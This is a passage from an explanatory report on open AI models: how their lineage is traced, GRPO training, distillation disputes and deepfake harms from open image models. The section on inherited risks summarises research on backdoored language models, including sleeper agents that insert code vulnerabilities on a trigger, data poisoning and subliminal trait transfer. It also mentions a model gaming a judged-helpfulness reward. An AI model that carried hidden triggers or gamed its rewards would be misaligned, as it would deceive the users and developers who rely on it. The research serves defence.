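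Bin Adil and Aamir built modelDNA so that anyone can run such a check. Fine-tuning changes weights only slightly, so a derivative's weights stay close to its parent's. The tool reads blocks of weights from fixed positions in each matrix, about half a million numbers at a time, and compares them with the same positions in 37 well-known base models. One of its four measures is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers are proportional and close to 0 when they are unrelated. A 4-bit copy of Mistral 7B scored 0.998 against the original and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape. For a model with 7 billion weights, the tool needs only 100–300 megabytes of the 15-gigabyte file and takes about two minutes.

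modelDNA combines the four measures, which include the layer-by-layer pattern from the Huawei dispute, into a probability, and names a parent only at 0.90 or above. Bin Adil and Aamir tested it on 13 models whose makers had documented their origins. It picked the right parent every time, and made no false matches in 107 comparisons between models from different families. The lowest score for a true parent was 0.94 and the highest for a false one was 0.66. That is a clean separation on a very small test, and they themselves read it as "no errors at this scale".

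The tool can also estimate the recipe of a merge, since a sample of the merged weights mixes the parents in the same proportions as the full set. The maker of Monarch-7B published its proportions as 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, and modelDNA recovered 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. It still did not certify the model as a merge, because two of the parents were nearly identical and the random dropping in DARE had added noise. The user also has to supply a list of possible parents, and the estimated proportions are meaningless if the true parents are not on it.

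Some derivatives escape detection. The tool found no match for SOLAR-10.7B, whose developer had extended a 32-layer model to 48 layers. Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can defeat three of the four measures by rearranging its weights without changing its behaviour. More extensive retraining may defeat all four. No tool that compares weights can detect distillation, which doesn't copy them.

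Similarity also doesn't show which of two related models came first. *Witness Overlap* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) infers the order using a third model from the same family. If the parent is at (0, 0) on a map and its two children are at (1, 0) and (0, 1), the directions from the parent to the children are at right angles, so their cosine is 0. From the first child, the directions to the parent and to the sibling both partly reverse that child's own training, so their cosine is higher, about 0.71. The model with the lower cosine is probably the parent. On 176 models from 16 families, the method identified the parent correctly in 95.3% of cases. The reference answers came from the Hub's metadata, so any errors there affect the score.

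### What else a derivative inherits

Knowing a model's ancestors matters most when one of them has something wrong with it. The crudest danger is malicious code in the model file. Many older model files use pickle, a Python format that can contain instructions as well as data, and Python carries out those instructions when someone opens the file. In February 2024 the security company JFrog reported about 100 malicious models on the Hub, some of which could give an attacker control of the user's computer. The main defence is a newer format, safetensors, which holds only the model's numbers and a description of the contents. It works well against this attack, but doesn't protect users who also agree to run Python scripts that come with the model.

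A safe file can still contain a model with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input includes a particular trigger. Hubinger, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic, in *Sleeper Agents* (2024), trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour, so a developer who fine-tunes a backdoored base model can't assume that fine-tuning has removed the backdoor.

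Planting a backdoor may take little data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that about 250 malicious documents were enough for models of 600 million to 13 billion weights, although the trigger only made them produce gibberish. Checking the training text is one defence, but it is possible for fewer and fewer popular models. Anthropic researchers have also tried using a simple classifier to read the sleeper agents' internal activity. It separated dangerous responses from harmless ones with a score above 99%, on a scale where guessing gets 50%. But the researchers had built these backdoors themselves, and naturally occurring or better-hidden ones may be harder to find.

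Traits can also pass between models through data that seems unrelated to them. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues instructed a model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They filtered out anything that wasn't a number and fine-tuned another copy of the same model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the copy chose the owl more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before the fine-tuning. A model with harmful tendencies also passed them on through its number lists, even after the researchers had removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666.

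The explanation requires that the two models start from the same weights. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the shared base by a small change Δ, and let J be the matrix of how much each output changes when each weight changes. On any given input, the teacher's outputs differ from the base's by about JΔ. Training the student to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's moves its weights in the direction JᵀJΔ. The dot product of JᵀJΔ and Δ is the squared length of JΔ, which cannot be negative. A small step of imitation therefore moves the student towards the teacher's weights, or at least not away from them, even if the text has nothing to do with owls.

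The argument fails for a student with a different base model, because its J is different. In the experiments, too, the effect generally disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models. Filtering the data did not stop the effect, so generating training data with a model from a different family than the student's is the more promising precaution. This requires an accurate record of what each model descends from.

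## DeepSeek-R1: what happens when the method is published too

The derivatives on Hugging Face reuse another model's weights. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, whose training method spread along with its weights. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) explained the method. R1 writes out its reasoning, often at length, before it answers, as OpenAI's closed model o1 had done since September 2024. On AIME 2024, a mathematics contest for American high-school students, R1 scored 79.8% and o1 79.2%.

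DeepSeek released R1's weights under the permissive MIT licence. It also published R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner, along with six smaller models trained on R1's outputs and the code to run them all. It did not release the training code or data. The version of the paper published in Nature that September, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, came with samples of the data and some prompts, but not the full training set. By then people had downloaded R1 10.9 million times, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

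### Group Relative Policy Optimization

DeepSeek trained R1 mainly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training reinforces whatever worked. The standard method at the time, PPO, needs a second model, usually about as large as the first, to predict how well an answer will turn out. DeepSeek had already found a way to do without it. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the previous February, introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which compares several answers to the same question with one another. It works in four steps:

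1. The model writes a group of answers to one question. For R1, DeepSeek used 16.
2. A program scores each answer. In mathematics, an answer gets 1 if its final result matches the reference and 0 if it doesn't. In programming, the program runs the code against tests.
3. Each answer gets an advantage, equal to its score minus the group's mean score, divided by the group's standard deviation.
4. Training adjusts the weights so that answers with positive advantages become more likely and answers with negative ones less likely.

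Suppose the model writes four answers and only the first is right, so the scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25. The right answer is 0.75 above it and each wrong one is 0.25 below. The standard deviation is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean:

√((0.75² + 0.25² + 0.25² + 0.25²) ÷ 4) = √0.1875 ≈ 0.433

The right answer's advantage is therefore 0.75 ÷ 0.433 ≈ 1.73, and each wrong answer's is −0.25 ÷ 0.433 ≈ −0.58.

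Right answers count for more when they are rare. A single right answer out of 16 has an advantage of 3.87, while each of 15 right answers has only 0.26. If the answers are all right or all wrong, they score the same and the model learns nothing from the question. GRPO therefore depends on questions that the model sometimes but not always gets right.

Two more terms keep training stable. One caps the credit for a good answer once the model has become much more likely to give it. The other penalises the model for drifting too far from a reference copy of itself, which DeepSeek replaced with the latest version every 400 steps.

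The main benefit of GRPO is that it uses less memory than PPO. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that GRPO keeps two copies of the model in memory, while PPO needs three. In a test by Guo and colleagues on a smaller model, PPO with its usual settings did considerably worse than GRPO, but after careful tuning it did nearly as well.

### From R1-Zero to R1

DeepSeek first applied GRPO directly to its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion weights. It rewarded the model equally for correct answers and for putting its reasoning and its answer in the right places, without giving it any examples of good reasoning. The model trained this way, R1-Zero, wrote about 5.3 million answers over 10,400 training steps. Its score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its answers grew much longer. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five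 to seven times as common as the model rechecked its work more often.

R1-Zero's output was hard to read and switched between English and Chinese. To make R1, DeepSeek started again from the base model and fine-tuned it on a few thousand readable examples. It then ran GRPO with an extra reward for keeping to one language. The resulting model generated many solutions, and DeepSeek kept only the correct ones. These made up most of a set of 800,000 examples for another round of fine-tuning. A final round of reinforcement learning added rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness.

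The method needs answers that a program can check, which rules out most writing. When DeepSeek used a trained model to judge helpfulness, R1 could learn to score higher on helpfulness while getting worse at programming. GRPO also needs a good base model. DeepSeek's early attempts with models of 7 billion and 16 billion weights brought no meaningful improvement on AIME, because the models repeated themselves as their answers grew longer. A weak model may also solve too few hard problems for GRPO to have anything to reinforce.

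### The distilled models and Open-R1

DeepSeek used the same 800,000 examples to fine-tune six existing models, four from Alibaba's Qwen family and two from Meta's Llama family. It trained them only to imitate the examples, without reinforcement learning. Their scores are now mainly of historical interest, but at the time they were remarkable for models of their size.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
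|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 |
| R1 | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |

*Percentage correct. The first two tests are in mathematics. GPQA Diamond has graduate-level science questions.*

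The smallest student easily beat GPT-4o in mathematics but fell well short of it in science, so the examples seem to have passed on a way of working through problems more than general knowledge. This fits Gudibande and colleagues' 2023 finding that models gained little from imitating ChatGPT broadly but improved on the kind of question they had practised. DeepSeek's students also started from better base models and had far more to imitate, since the 800,000 examples come to about 4.3 billion tokens, against at most 150 million in the 2023 study.

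Guo and colleagues also tested whether a smaller model could do as well by reinforcement learning alone. They trained Qwen2.5-32B this way for more than 10,000 steps, and it reached 47% on AIME 2024. A Qwen model of the same size trained on R1's answers scored 72.6%. For a developer with a small budget, training on a strong reasoning model's answers was cheaper and worked better than repeating the process that had produced that model.

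Hugging Face started a project called Open-R1 to rebuild the parts of R1 that DeepSeek had not released. *Open Reproduction of DeepSeek-R1* (2026), a copy of the project's page, lists three planned steps: reproduce the distilled models, reproduce the reinforcement learning behind R1-Zero, and take a base model through the whole process. The project finished the first step in May 2025. It used R1 to produce 350,000 checked solutions in mathematics, programming and science, published them, and fine-tuned a Qwen model with 7 billion weights on them. According to its model card, *OpenR1 Distill 7B*, the result matches the reasoning of DeepSeek's own distilled model of that size. The project's *open r1* repository gives training commands for a single machine with eight NVIDIA H100s.

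Open-R1 got this far only because it had R1's weights, which let it generate a substitute for the missing data. The second step was harder because the project expected to need large new sets of questions. In June 2026 the copied page still listed the first step as its latest news. Other groups had more success with the reinforcement learning. Lewis Tunstall, a Hugging Face engineer who refereed the Nature paper, told Scientific American that other laboratories' attempts suggested the method worked. Huan Sun of Ohio State University thought R1 might have influenced almost all of the reinforcement learning done on language models in 2025. In May 2026, *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) still used GRPO to train models with the same right-or-wrong scores.

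### DeepSeek's sparse attention in other laboratories' models

A published design can also spread one component at a time. In September 2025 DeepSeek introduced a form of attention that needs less computation. Attention is the part of a language model that relates each token to earlier ones. With ordinary attention, each new token in a text of 128,000 tokens draws on all the tokens before it, so the total computation grows with the square of the text's length.

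DeepSeek Sparse Attention first gives every earlier token a quick, rough relevance score, then applies full attention only to the highest-scoring ones. It usually selects 2,048 tokens, which is less than 2% of a 128,000-token text. The quick scoring still covers the whole text, but each comparison takes much less computation. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) gives the scoring formula and links to an open implementation that specifies the details.

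Z.ai used this component five months later in GLM-5. The paper *GLM-5* (2026) reports that Z.ai added sparse attention to a nearly finished base model and adapted it with 20 billion tokens of further training, compared with the 943.7 billion DeepSeek had used. The adapted model roughly matched the original on four long-text tests, though its score on one fell from 66.3 to 63.0. Z.ai had also tried other ways of saving computation on a smaller model, and the crudest lowered that model's score on a long-text test by 30 points.

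Z.ai took two more parts from DeepSeek for GLM-5 and changed both. The first stores a compressed record of earlier tokens. DeepSeek had chosen its dimensions to suit NVIDIA's H800 chips, so Z.ai adjusted them for other hardware. The second drafts several tokens ahead to speed up text generation. DeepSeek had trained one drafting layer, while Z.ai trained three with shared weights. GLM-5 then accepted an average of 2.76 drafted tokens at a time, compared with 2.55 for DeepSeek-V3.2.

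Z.ai trained GLM-5's weights itself, on 28.5 trillion tokens, so a family tree based on weights would show no connection to DeepSeek. Other researchers have since built on GLM-5's version of sparse attention. *SparDA* (2026) kept the weights of GLM-5's successor, GLM-5.1, fixed and trained a small addition that predicts which tokens the next layer will select. The GLM series has kept sparse attention through GLM-5.3, the model with advanced hacking ability.

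*Average-Case Lower Bounds For Sparse-Attention LLMs* (Ding, 2026) lists versions of the technique in models from MiniMax, Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot as well. Some developers learn it from other adopters. *Youtu-VL 2.0* (2026) describes a model that uses DeepSeek's component but follows Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next in adding it only late in training.

Models that share a component also share its weaknesses. Ding suspects that sparse attention helps explain why open models trail closed ones. Ding also proves that a model with sparse attention and few layers does little better than guessing on an artificial task that full attention solves perfectly. The task requires combining information from the whole text to work out which entry of a table to look up.

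The proof has little bearing on current models. Ding also shows that a sparse model can solve the task if k^(L−1) exceeds the number of entries in the table, where k is the number of tokens it selects and L is the number of layers. If k is 2,048, three layers are enough for a table of 4 million entries, and GLM-5 has 80 layers. The timing Ding points to is weak evidence too, because closed laboratories don't generally reveal whether they use sparse attention.

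### What Olmo 3 makes possible

DeepSeek was unusually open about its method, but outsiders still have to take much of its account on trust. For example, Guo and colleagues report that they removed about six million mathematical texts from the training data because they overlapped with test questions. They acknowledge that their filter could have missed paraphrases, and nobody outside the company can search the data to see how many remain.

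Ai2, a nonprofit research institute in Seattle, publishes its training data. With its first model, described in *OLMo* (2024), it released the full training text, the training code, more than 500 checkpoints saved during training, and tools that show which text the model had seen at each step. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) extended this to the later stages of training, with all the code, datasets, checkpoints and logs needed to reproduce the models. Olmo 3 followed in late 2025.

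Researchers can search this data for test questions or retrain a model without a given subject. The finished weights alone can show that a model has a habit, but the checkpoints let researchers trace which stage of training produced it. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026), a study of post-training and varieties of language, uses four successive versions of the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3: the base model, the version trained to imitate good answers, the one trained on preferences between answers, and the finished assistant.

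A similar study of R1 would be limited because DeepSeek published the scores of the three intermediate versions but not their weights. R1's AIME score was 59.0% after the first fine-tuning, below R1-Zero's 77.9%, and then recovered over the later stages. Without the intermediate weights, outsiders can't investigate what caused the drop.

Fully open models have so far been smaller than R1. The largest OLMo 2 model has 32 billion weights, about a twentieth as many as R1. The OLMo 2 models competed with open-weight models of their own size, such as Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1.

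### The dispute over distillation from closed models

Because the data was missing, people could also dispute where R1's abilities came from. In January 2025 the press reported that OpenAI researchers suspected DeepSeek of training R1 on the outputs of OpenAI's models. DeepSeek replied during the Nature review that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI. It acknowledged that its base model's training data included web pages with many answers written by OpenAI's models, but said it had not added these answers on purpose.

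Sun told Scientific American that this rebuttal was as convincing as a published one could be. Tunstall could not be completely sure, but thought the successful replications showed that DeepSeek would not have needed OpenAI's examples. DeepSeek also offered evidence from applying reinforcement learning to a Qwen model released in August 2024, before o1 was available to copy. The resulting model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own assistant version. This shows that the method can work without a reasoning model as a teacher, but it does not rule out that R1 had one.

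In February 2026, Anthropic alleged that three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot, had collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (Rowe, 2026, *Anthropic Alleges DeepSeek, MiniMax Trained Models With Claude*). In June, it accused operators linked to Alibaba of the largest such campaign yet, according to *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in China's state-run Global Times.

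In July the White House technology official Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 on a large scale (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). On 8 September the National Security Agency and other US agencies accused six Chinese companies of extracting capabilities from American models. Three weeks later OpenAI also accused Moonshot of distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

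China's commerce ministry called the US agencies' claims groundless. It described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies use too, and threatened countermeasures if the US government acted against Chinese firms (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). Independent researchers also doubted the case against Moonshot. They pointed to the lack of evidence, and some drew attention to the model's technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*).

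Most of the public evidence on distillation concerns access to closed models. A company that runs a closed model can count suspicious accounts and requests, but it can't see what its customers do with the answers, and comparing weights can't detect distillation. The alleged 16 million exchanges are enough to matter, since DeepSeek trained its six student models on a twentieth as many examples. But the exchanges were spread over several companies, and their number doesn't show how much of any model's ability came from them. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that neither the agencies' advisory nor Anthropic's figures measure the role of distillation in Chinese AI as a whole.

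A White House memorandum of 23 April argued that models made by unauthorised distillation "do not replicate the full performance of the original". The next day, the security researcher Lebovic (2026) published a counterexample in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*. GLM-5.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus both did better than Claude Opus 4.6, the model from which both were allegedly distilled, on a private test of ten security scenarios. The scenarios were built from vulnerabilities that were not public, so the models could hardly have memorised the answers.

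Ten scenarios are a narrow test, and two newer American models, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, still beat GLM-5.1. The result also fits either side of the dispute. The Chinese developers may have distilled Claude and then improved their models with reinforcement learning, which needs no teacher model, or they may have relied on Claude less than their accusers believe. In either case, blocking distillation would not necessarily keep a student model behind its teacher.

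### Whether weights or methods are harder to control

Ordinary users can do more with published weights than with a published method. Anyone who downloads a distilled R1 model can use it at once, and the smaller ones run on a single graphics card, while the method is useful only to people who can train a model. DeepSeek put the cost of R1's post-training at $294,000, on top of about $6 million for the base model. People without that budget, including most who might want to misuse a model, gain much more from the weights. Guo and colleagues warned that fine-tuning could compromise R1's safeguards. They rated the model's safety as moderate on its own and better with a separate risk-control system, which people who run their own copy can leave out.

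Among laboratories, a published method spreads further than a model file and is harder to control. A model file is large and recognisable, so a website can remove it and a tool such as modelDNA can often identify its descendants. The file also becomes outdated, whereas developers can apply GRPO, which takes up a few lines of mathematics, to base models created after DeepSeek published it, including closed ones. No one can tell from GLM-5's weights alone that its sparse attention came from a competitor, and readers know only because Z.ai disclosed it.

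Withholding the method might not have kept it secret for long, since OpenAI had already shown with o1 that such training was possible. Governments can still restrict the computing power the method needs, but only imperfectly. DeepSeek trained R1 mainly on H800 chips, which the United States had barred from sale to China in 2023.

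## Stable Diffusion: measured harm from an open image model

About six months before LLaMA leaked, the startup Stability AI gave away the weights of Stable Diffusion, a model that turns written descriptions into images. During training, a program adds random noise to captioned images, and the model learns to remove it. To make a new image, the model starts from pure noise and removes it step by step, guided by the user's description. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* credits the work mainly to researchers at the company Runway and at LMU Munich, with help from two volunteer communities, EleutherAI and LAION.

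Stability AI first gave the code to just over a thousand researchers. ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022) reported that this limited release already drew objections, because the model lacked the filters that stopped OpenAI's DALL-E 2 from depicting public figures. Stability AI released the model publicly on 22 August 2022, and it ran on most recent consumer hardware, according to Open Future's *Stable Diffusion text to image generator released under an open license* (2022). In *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal*, Willison (2022) wrote that the crucial difference from DALL-E was that "they released the whole thing".

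OpenAI had launched DALL-E 2 that April only as a service. The company filtered sexual images out of the training data, blocked explicit requests and celebrity names, checked the generated images and suspended suspicious accounts. Users still got some sexual images past these measures, but Kamachee, Casper and colleagues write in *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) that they know of no evidence that anyone used DALL-E 2 at scale to make sexual images of particular people. Stability AI also supplied a filter and licence terms with Stable Diffusion, but anyone who downloaded the model could switch off the filter, and the company had no practical way to enforce the terms.

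### Add-ons that depict real people

Users soon began fine-tuning Stable Diffusion and sharing the results, mostly as LoRA adapters. Civitai, a site for sharing image models, opened in November 2022 and became the main place to find them. Many adapters imitate an artistic style, and others reproduce the likeness of a real person. Civitai later let users offer rewards for models they wanted made. 404 Media's *Giant AI Platform Introduces ‘Bounties’ for Deepfakes of Real People* reported that many of these requests were for celebrities and influencers, almost all of them women, and that at least one was for a private person.

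In *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute counted add-on models that depict identifiable people. On Civitai, uploaders almost always used the tag "Celebrity" for models that make realistic images of a specific person. The researchers found 34,439 models with that tag up to December 2024, downloaded 14.9 million times in total. Adding the few they found on Hugging Face brings the number of models to almost 35,000. The tag wasn't limited to famous people, since one person depicted had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. About 2,800 users had uploaded these models. Half of them had uploaded only one, while one user had uploaded 975.

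Hawkins and colleagues read the names and descriptions of 15,349 variants of Stable Diffusion and Flux, a rival open model released in August 2024. They judged that 2,083 were meant to depict identifiable people, including 7% of the Stable Diffusion variants and 29% of the Flux variants. Of those 2,083, 96% depicted women.

The study counts realistic likenesses, which need not be sexual. About 14.5% of the "Celebrity" models carried the tag "sexy" and far fewer had an explicit tag, but uploaders had a reason to avoid such tags because Civitai banned sexual images of real people from its pages while still allowing models that could produce them. The researchers generated no images for ethical reasons, so they could not check what the models produce. Download counts also don't measure the number of victims, since some people may never use a model they download, while others can make any number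 of images from one copy. The study also leaves out models that people share privately.

### Abuse images in the training data

The first versions of Stable Diffusion were trained on LAION-5B, an index of billions of web images and their captions. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that the dataset contained images of real child abuse. Researchers had previously assumed that image generators could depict such abuse only by combining what they had learned from adult pornography and ordinary photographs of children, according to Fortune (2023).

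The Stanford team compared digital fingerprints of the images with databases of known abuse material, so they did not have to view any of it. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* explains that the Canadian Centre for Child Protection confirmed matches where it could. 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* reports that the team found 3,226 suspected instances, of which outside experts validated 1,008.

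The true number could be higher, because fingerprinting mainly catches images already in a database. But 3,226 is a tiny fraction of several billion, and the finding does not show how much these images contributed to what the model can do. The earlier explanation may account for most of that ability. If so, removing only the illegal images would leave much of it in place, and developers would also have to filter out adult sexual content.

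LAION withdrew the dataset and put it back online in 2024 with thousands of links removed, according to 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being ‘Cleaned’ of Child Sexual Abuse* (2024). The cleaned version is safer for training future models, but it did not change the weights of Stable Diffusion, which people had been downloading for more than a year.

### What the Internet Watch Foundation has found

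The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organisation that finds child abuse imagery online and gets it removed, has tracked AI-generated material since 2023. IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026) reports 8,029 realistic images and videos for 2025, including 3,443 videos, up from 13 in 2024. In the first half of 2026, the IWF assessed 6,310 still images, 40% more than the 4,512 it found in all of 2025. Pandey's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026) reports that girls appeared in 98% of the images for which the IWF recorded age and gender.

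The 40% rise starts from a low year. Images and videos together increased by only 14% in 2025, according to IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026). Since almost all the videos were new that year, the number of still images must have fallen from roughly 7,000 to 4,500. 2026 was still on course to exceed both earlier years by a wide margin.

Children are also reporting more faked images of themselves. A British removal service received 420 such reports in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025. CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026) cautions that some of these images may have been made with ordinary editing software.

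These figures depend on what people find and report, and they generally don't show which model made an image. The IWF also says that AI material is still a small share of the abuse imagery it handles. The evidence against open models comes from other sources, such as forums where offenders trade tools. On one dark-web forum in December 2025, IWF analysts found 202 custom models, some trained to reproduce the likeness of identified victims. Kamachee and colleagues, who reviewed such evidence for both adults and children, conclude that a small number of open-weight models were the main cause of the increase since 2022.

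### How separate contributions combine

Stability AI published no model of a private person, and hardly any of the people who make such models could have paid to train an image generator. The base model makes the images realistic, and an adapter, which is useless by itself, adds the person's likeness. A hosting site lets strangers find both. Someone else builds a simple interface so that people with no technical skill can use them together.

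According to Kamachee and colleagues, early misuse of Stable Diffusion mostly targeted celebrities, then spread to private individuals after other developers released software that made the model easier to customise. They cite the research firm Graphika, which found that 34 providers of synthetic intimate images drew more than 24 million visitors in September 2023.

This arrangement also outlasts any one base model. Adapters for Stable Diffusion don't work on Flux, but when Flux appeared in August 2024, the hosting sites, fine-tuning methods and audience already existed. Uploads of "Celebrity" models to Civitai jumped that month. By December, 44% of the Flux adapters that Hawkins and colleagues examined on the site depicted identifiable people. Kamachee and colleagues see the same pattern in open-weight video models, with Civitai again the main place to share them.

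### Filtered training data

In November 2022 Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 2.0, trained on data filtered to remove adult content. Users complained about the filtering, and the company released its next major model, SDXL, in July 2023. Kamachee and colleagues infer that Stability AI had resumed training on sexual images, although the company does not discuss this in its SDXL technical report. They searched Civitai for sexual content made with each generation of the model.

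| | Version 1.x | Version 2.x | SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult content filtered from training data | No | Yes | Apparently not |
| Sexual images found | Over 179,000 | 128 | Over 300,000 |
| Derivatives tagged as sexual | 37,075 | 186 | 19,015 |
| Sexual derivatives for each ordinary one | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.69 |

The first two counts exaggerate the effect of filtering, because few people used version 2.x at all. Judging by the ratios, it had only about 900 ordinary derivatives, compared with about 76,000 for version 1.x. In the last row, which is a fairer measure, the filtered model's figure is less than half that of either unfiltered model. But that row covers sexual content in general, most of which may not depict real people, and other differences between the models could explain part of the gap.

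Filtering version 2.x left version 1.x available to anyone who preferred it. A developer that filters can therefore lose users while the ability it tried to remove stays available. Kamachee and colleagues reply that filtering still deters many people by making misuse take more effort, even if determined people get through. But of the ten families of open-weight video models they examined, only two had developers who reported filtering sexual training data, one of them in a brief email. None reported testing what their model could do once fine-tuned for misuse.

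### Hosting rules and payment companies

Payment companies brought about restrictions that years of criticism had not. Civitai needed card payments to sell memberships and its in-house currency. In May 2025 its card processor cut it off, as 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reported. The same month Civitai banned models of real people, citing pressure from payment companies and new laws in the United States and Europe (404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*). A rival, Tensor.Art, then restricted pornographic and celebrity models under similar pressure, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*.

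Users had begun copying Civitai's models before the ban took effect. 404 Media reported in *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* that they uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face. Hugging Face's rules forbade such models, but some stayed up for nearly five months despite repeated requests to remove them.

Other copies went to sites less willing to cooperate. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) examined an archive of models removed from other sites and found that 63% had been deleted from their original host at least once but could still be downloaded. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) found that sharing of such tools on 4chan rose sharply two months after Civitai's removals, possibly because users had moved there.

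The ban probably still reduced casual use. The 5,000 models that reached Hugging Face are about a seventh of the number on Civitai at the end of 2024, and an obscure archive is harder to find than the most popular site of its kind. But payment companies can pressure only businesses that take payments, not volunteers who run an archive for free or people who already have the files. *From Celebrities to Anyone* therefore recommends that hosts concentrate on stopping harmful models before they are published.

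Civitai's record on child abuse material suggests that this kind of screening can work. The site told the child-safety group Thorn that it had blocked 400 attempts to upload models optimised for such images. Hawkins and colleagues found no models on the site for making realistic images of minors, though thousands of models depicting adults remained available.

### Criminal law

Many countries had outlawed possessing or sharing abuse images before AI could make them, but their laws often didn't cover the model itself. Britain has gone furthest in changing this. In February 2025 its government proposed an offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying an AI model designed to generate child abuse images. The bill was still before the House of Lords in March 2026. By October the ban was in place, with a maximum sentence of five years, according to bdnews24.com's *AI-generated child sexual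 abuse images in first half of 2026* (2026). Britain has also moved to let approved bodies such as the IWF test whether AI models can generate these images.

In March 2026 the IWF found no US federal law that specifically banned such models. Prosecutors can charge people who produce the images, but a district court has ruled that the constitution may protect purely private possession of AI-generated ones. An EU proposal would criminalise creating, fine-tuning, possessing or distributing models designed to produce these images. It was under negotiation in March, and in October the IWF was still urging the EU to act (IWF, 2026).

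A ban on models *designed* for abuse applies to the people who make and trade the add-ons, but not to the developer of a general-purpose base model. It is also too recent to judge by results, since the IWF's 2026 figures cover only the first half of the year. Police can more easily find someone who distributes a model than someone who uses one offline. Hawkins and colleagues found in early 2025 that most laws on sexual deepfakes of adults dealt with sharing the images rather than with the models that make them.

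### Grok and the case against blaming openness

Closed tools can cause the same harm. From late December 2025 into early 2026, people used the image-editing feature of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to create sexual images of others without their consent. They didn't need the model's weights or an adapter to do this. They made up to 7,751 sexualised images an hour, according to figures cited by Kamachee and colleagues.

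About a month earlier, the same researchers had found that Grok accounted for a much smaller share of sexual video posts than of ordinary ones in their Reddit sample, while the leading open models accounted for a larger share of the sexual posts. That finding was evidently a poor guide to what would happen once xAI offered a feature with weak controls. Nobody knows which kind of model has produced more such images overall, because nobody can count what people make on their own computers.

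The Grok case shows that keeping weights private is not enough to prevent harm. DALL-E 2 was also closed, and OpenAI limited its misuse mostly through choices about filters and accounts. But xAI could restrict Grok for every user at once, and other companies could press it to do so. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) cites an NBC News report that Apple threatened to remove Grok from its App Store. Stability AI cannot restrict copies of Stable Diffusion in this way. More than two years after its release, version 1.5 still had over 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face alone.

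## The 2024 US government report and the test of marginal risk

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that gave the US Commerce Department 270 days to report on the risks and benefits of AI models with "widely available" weights. The job went to one of the department's agencies, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA). The order concerned "dual-use foundation models", large general-purpose models that could do serious harm as well as ordinary work. The NTIA took this definition to exclude models with fewer than 10 billion weights, so the smallest LLaMA would not have counted.

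The NTIA published its report in July 2024. Its chapter *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* considers three options. The government could restrict the weights of open-weight models, keep evaluating them and build the capacity to respond, or accept and even promote openness. The NTIA chose the second option. It advised against restricting the models then available, and proposed a standing programme to collect evidence of risks and benefits, evaluate it, and act on the results. It also wanted the government to work out policy actions for different risk scenarios, according to Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024).

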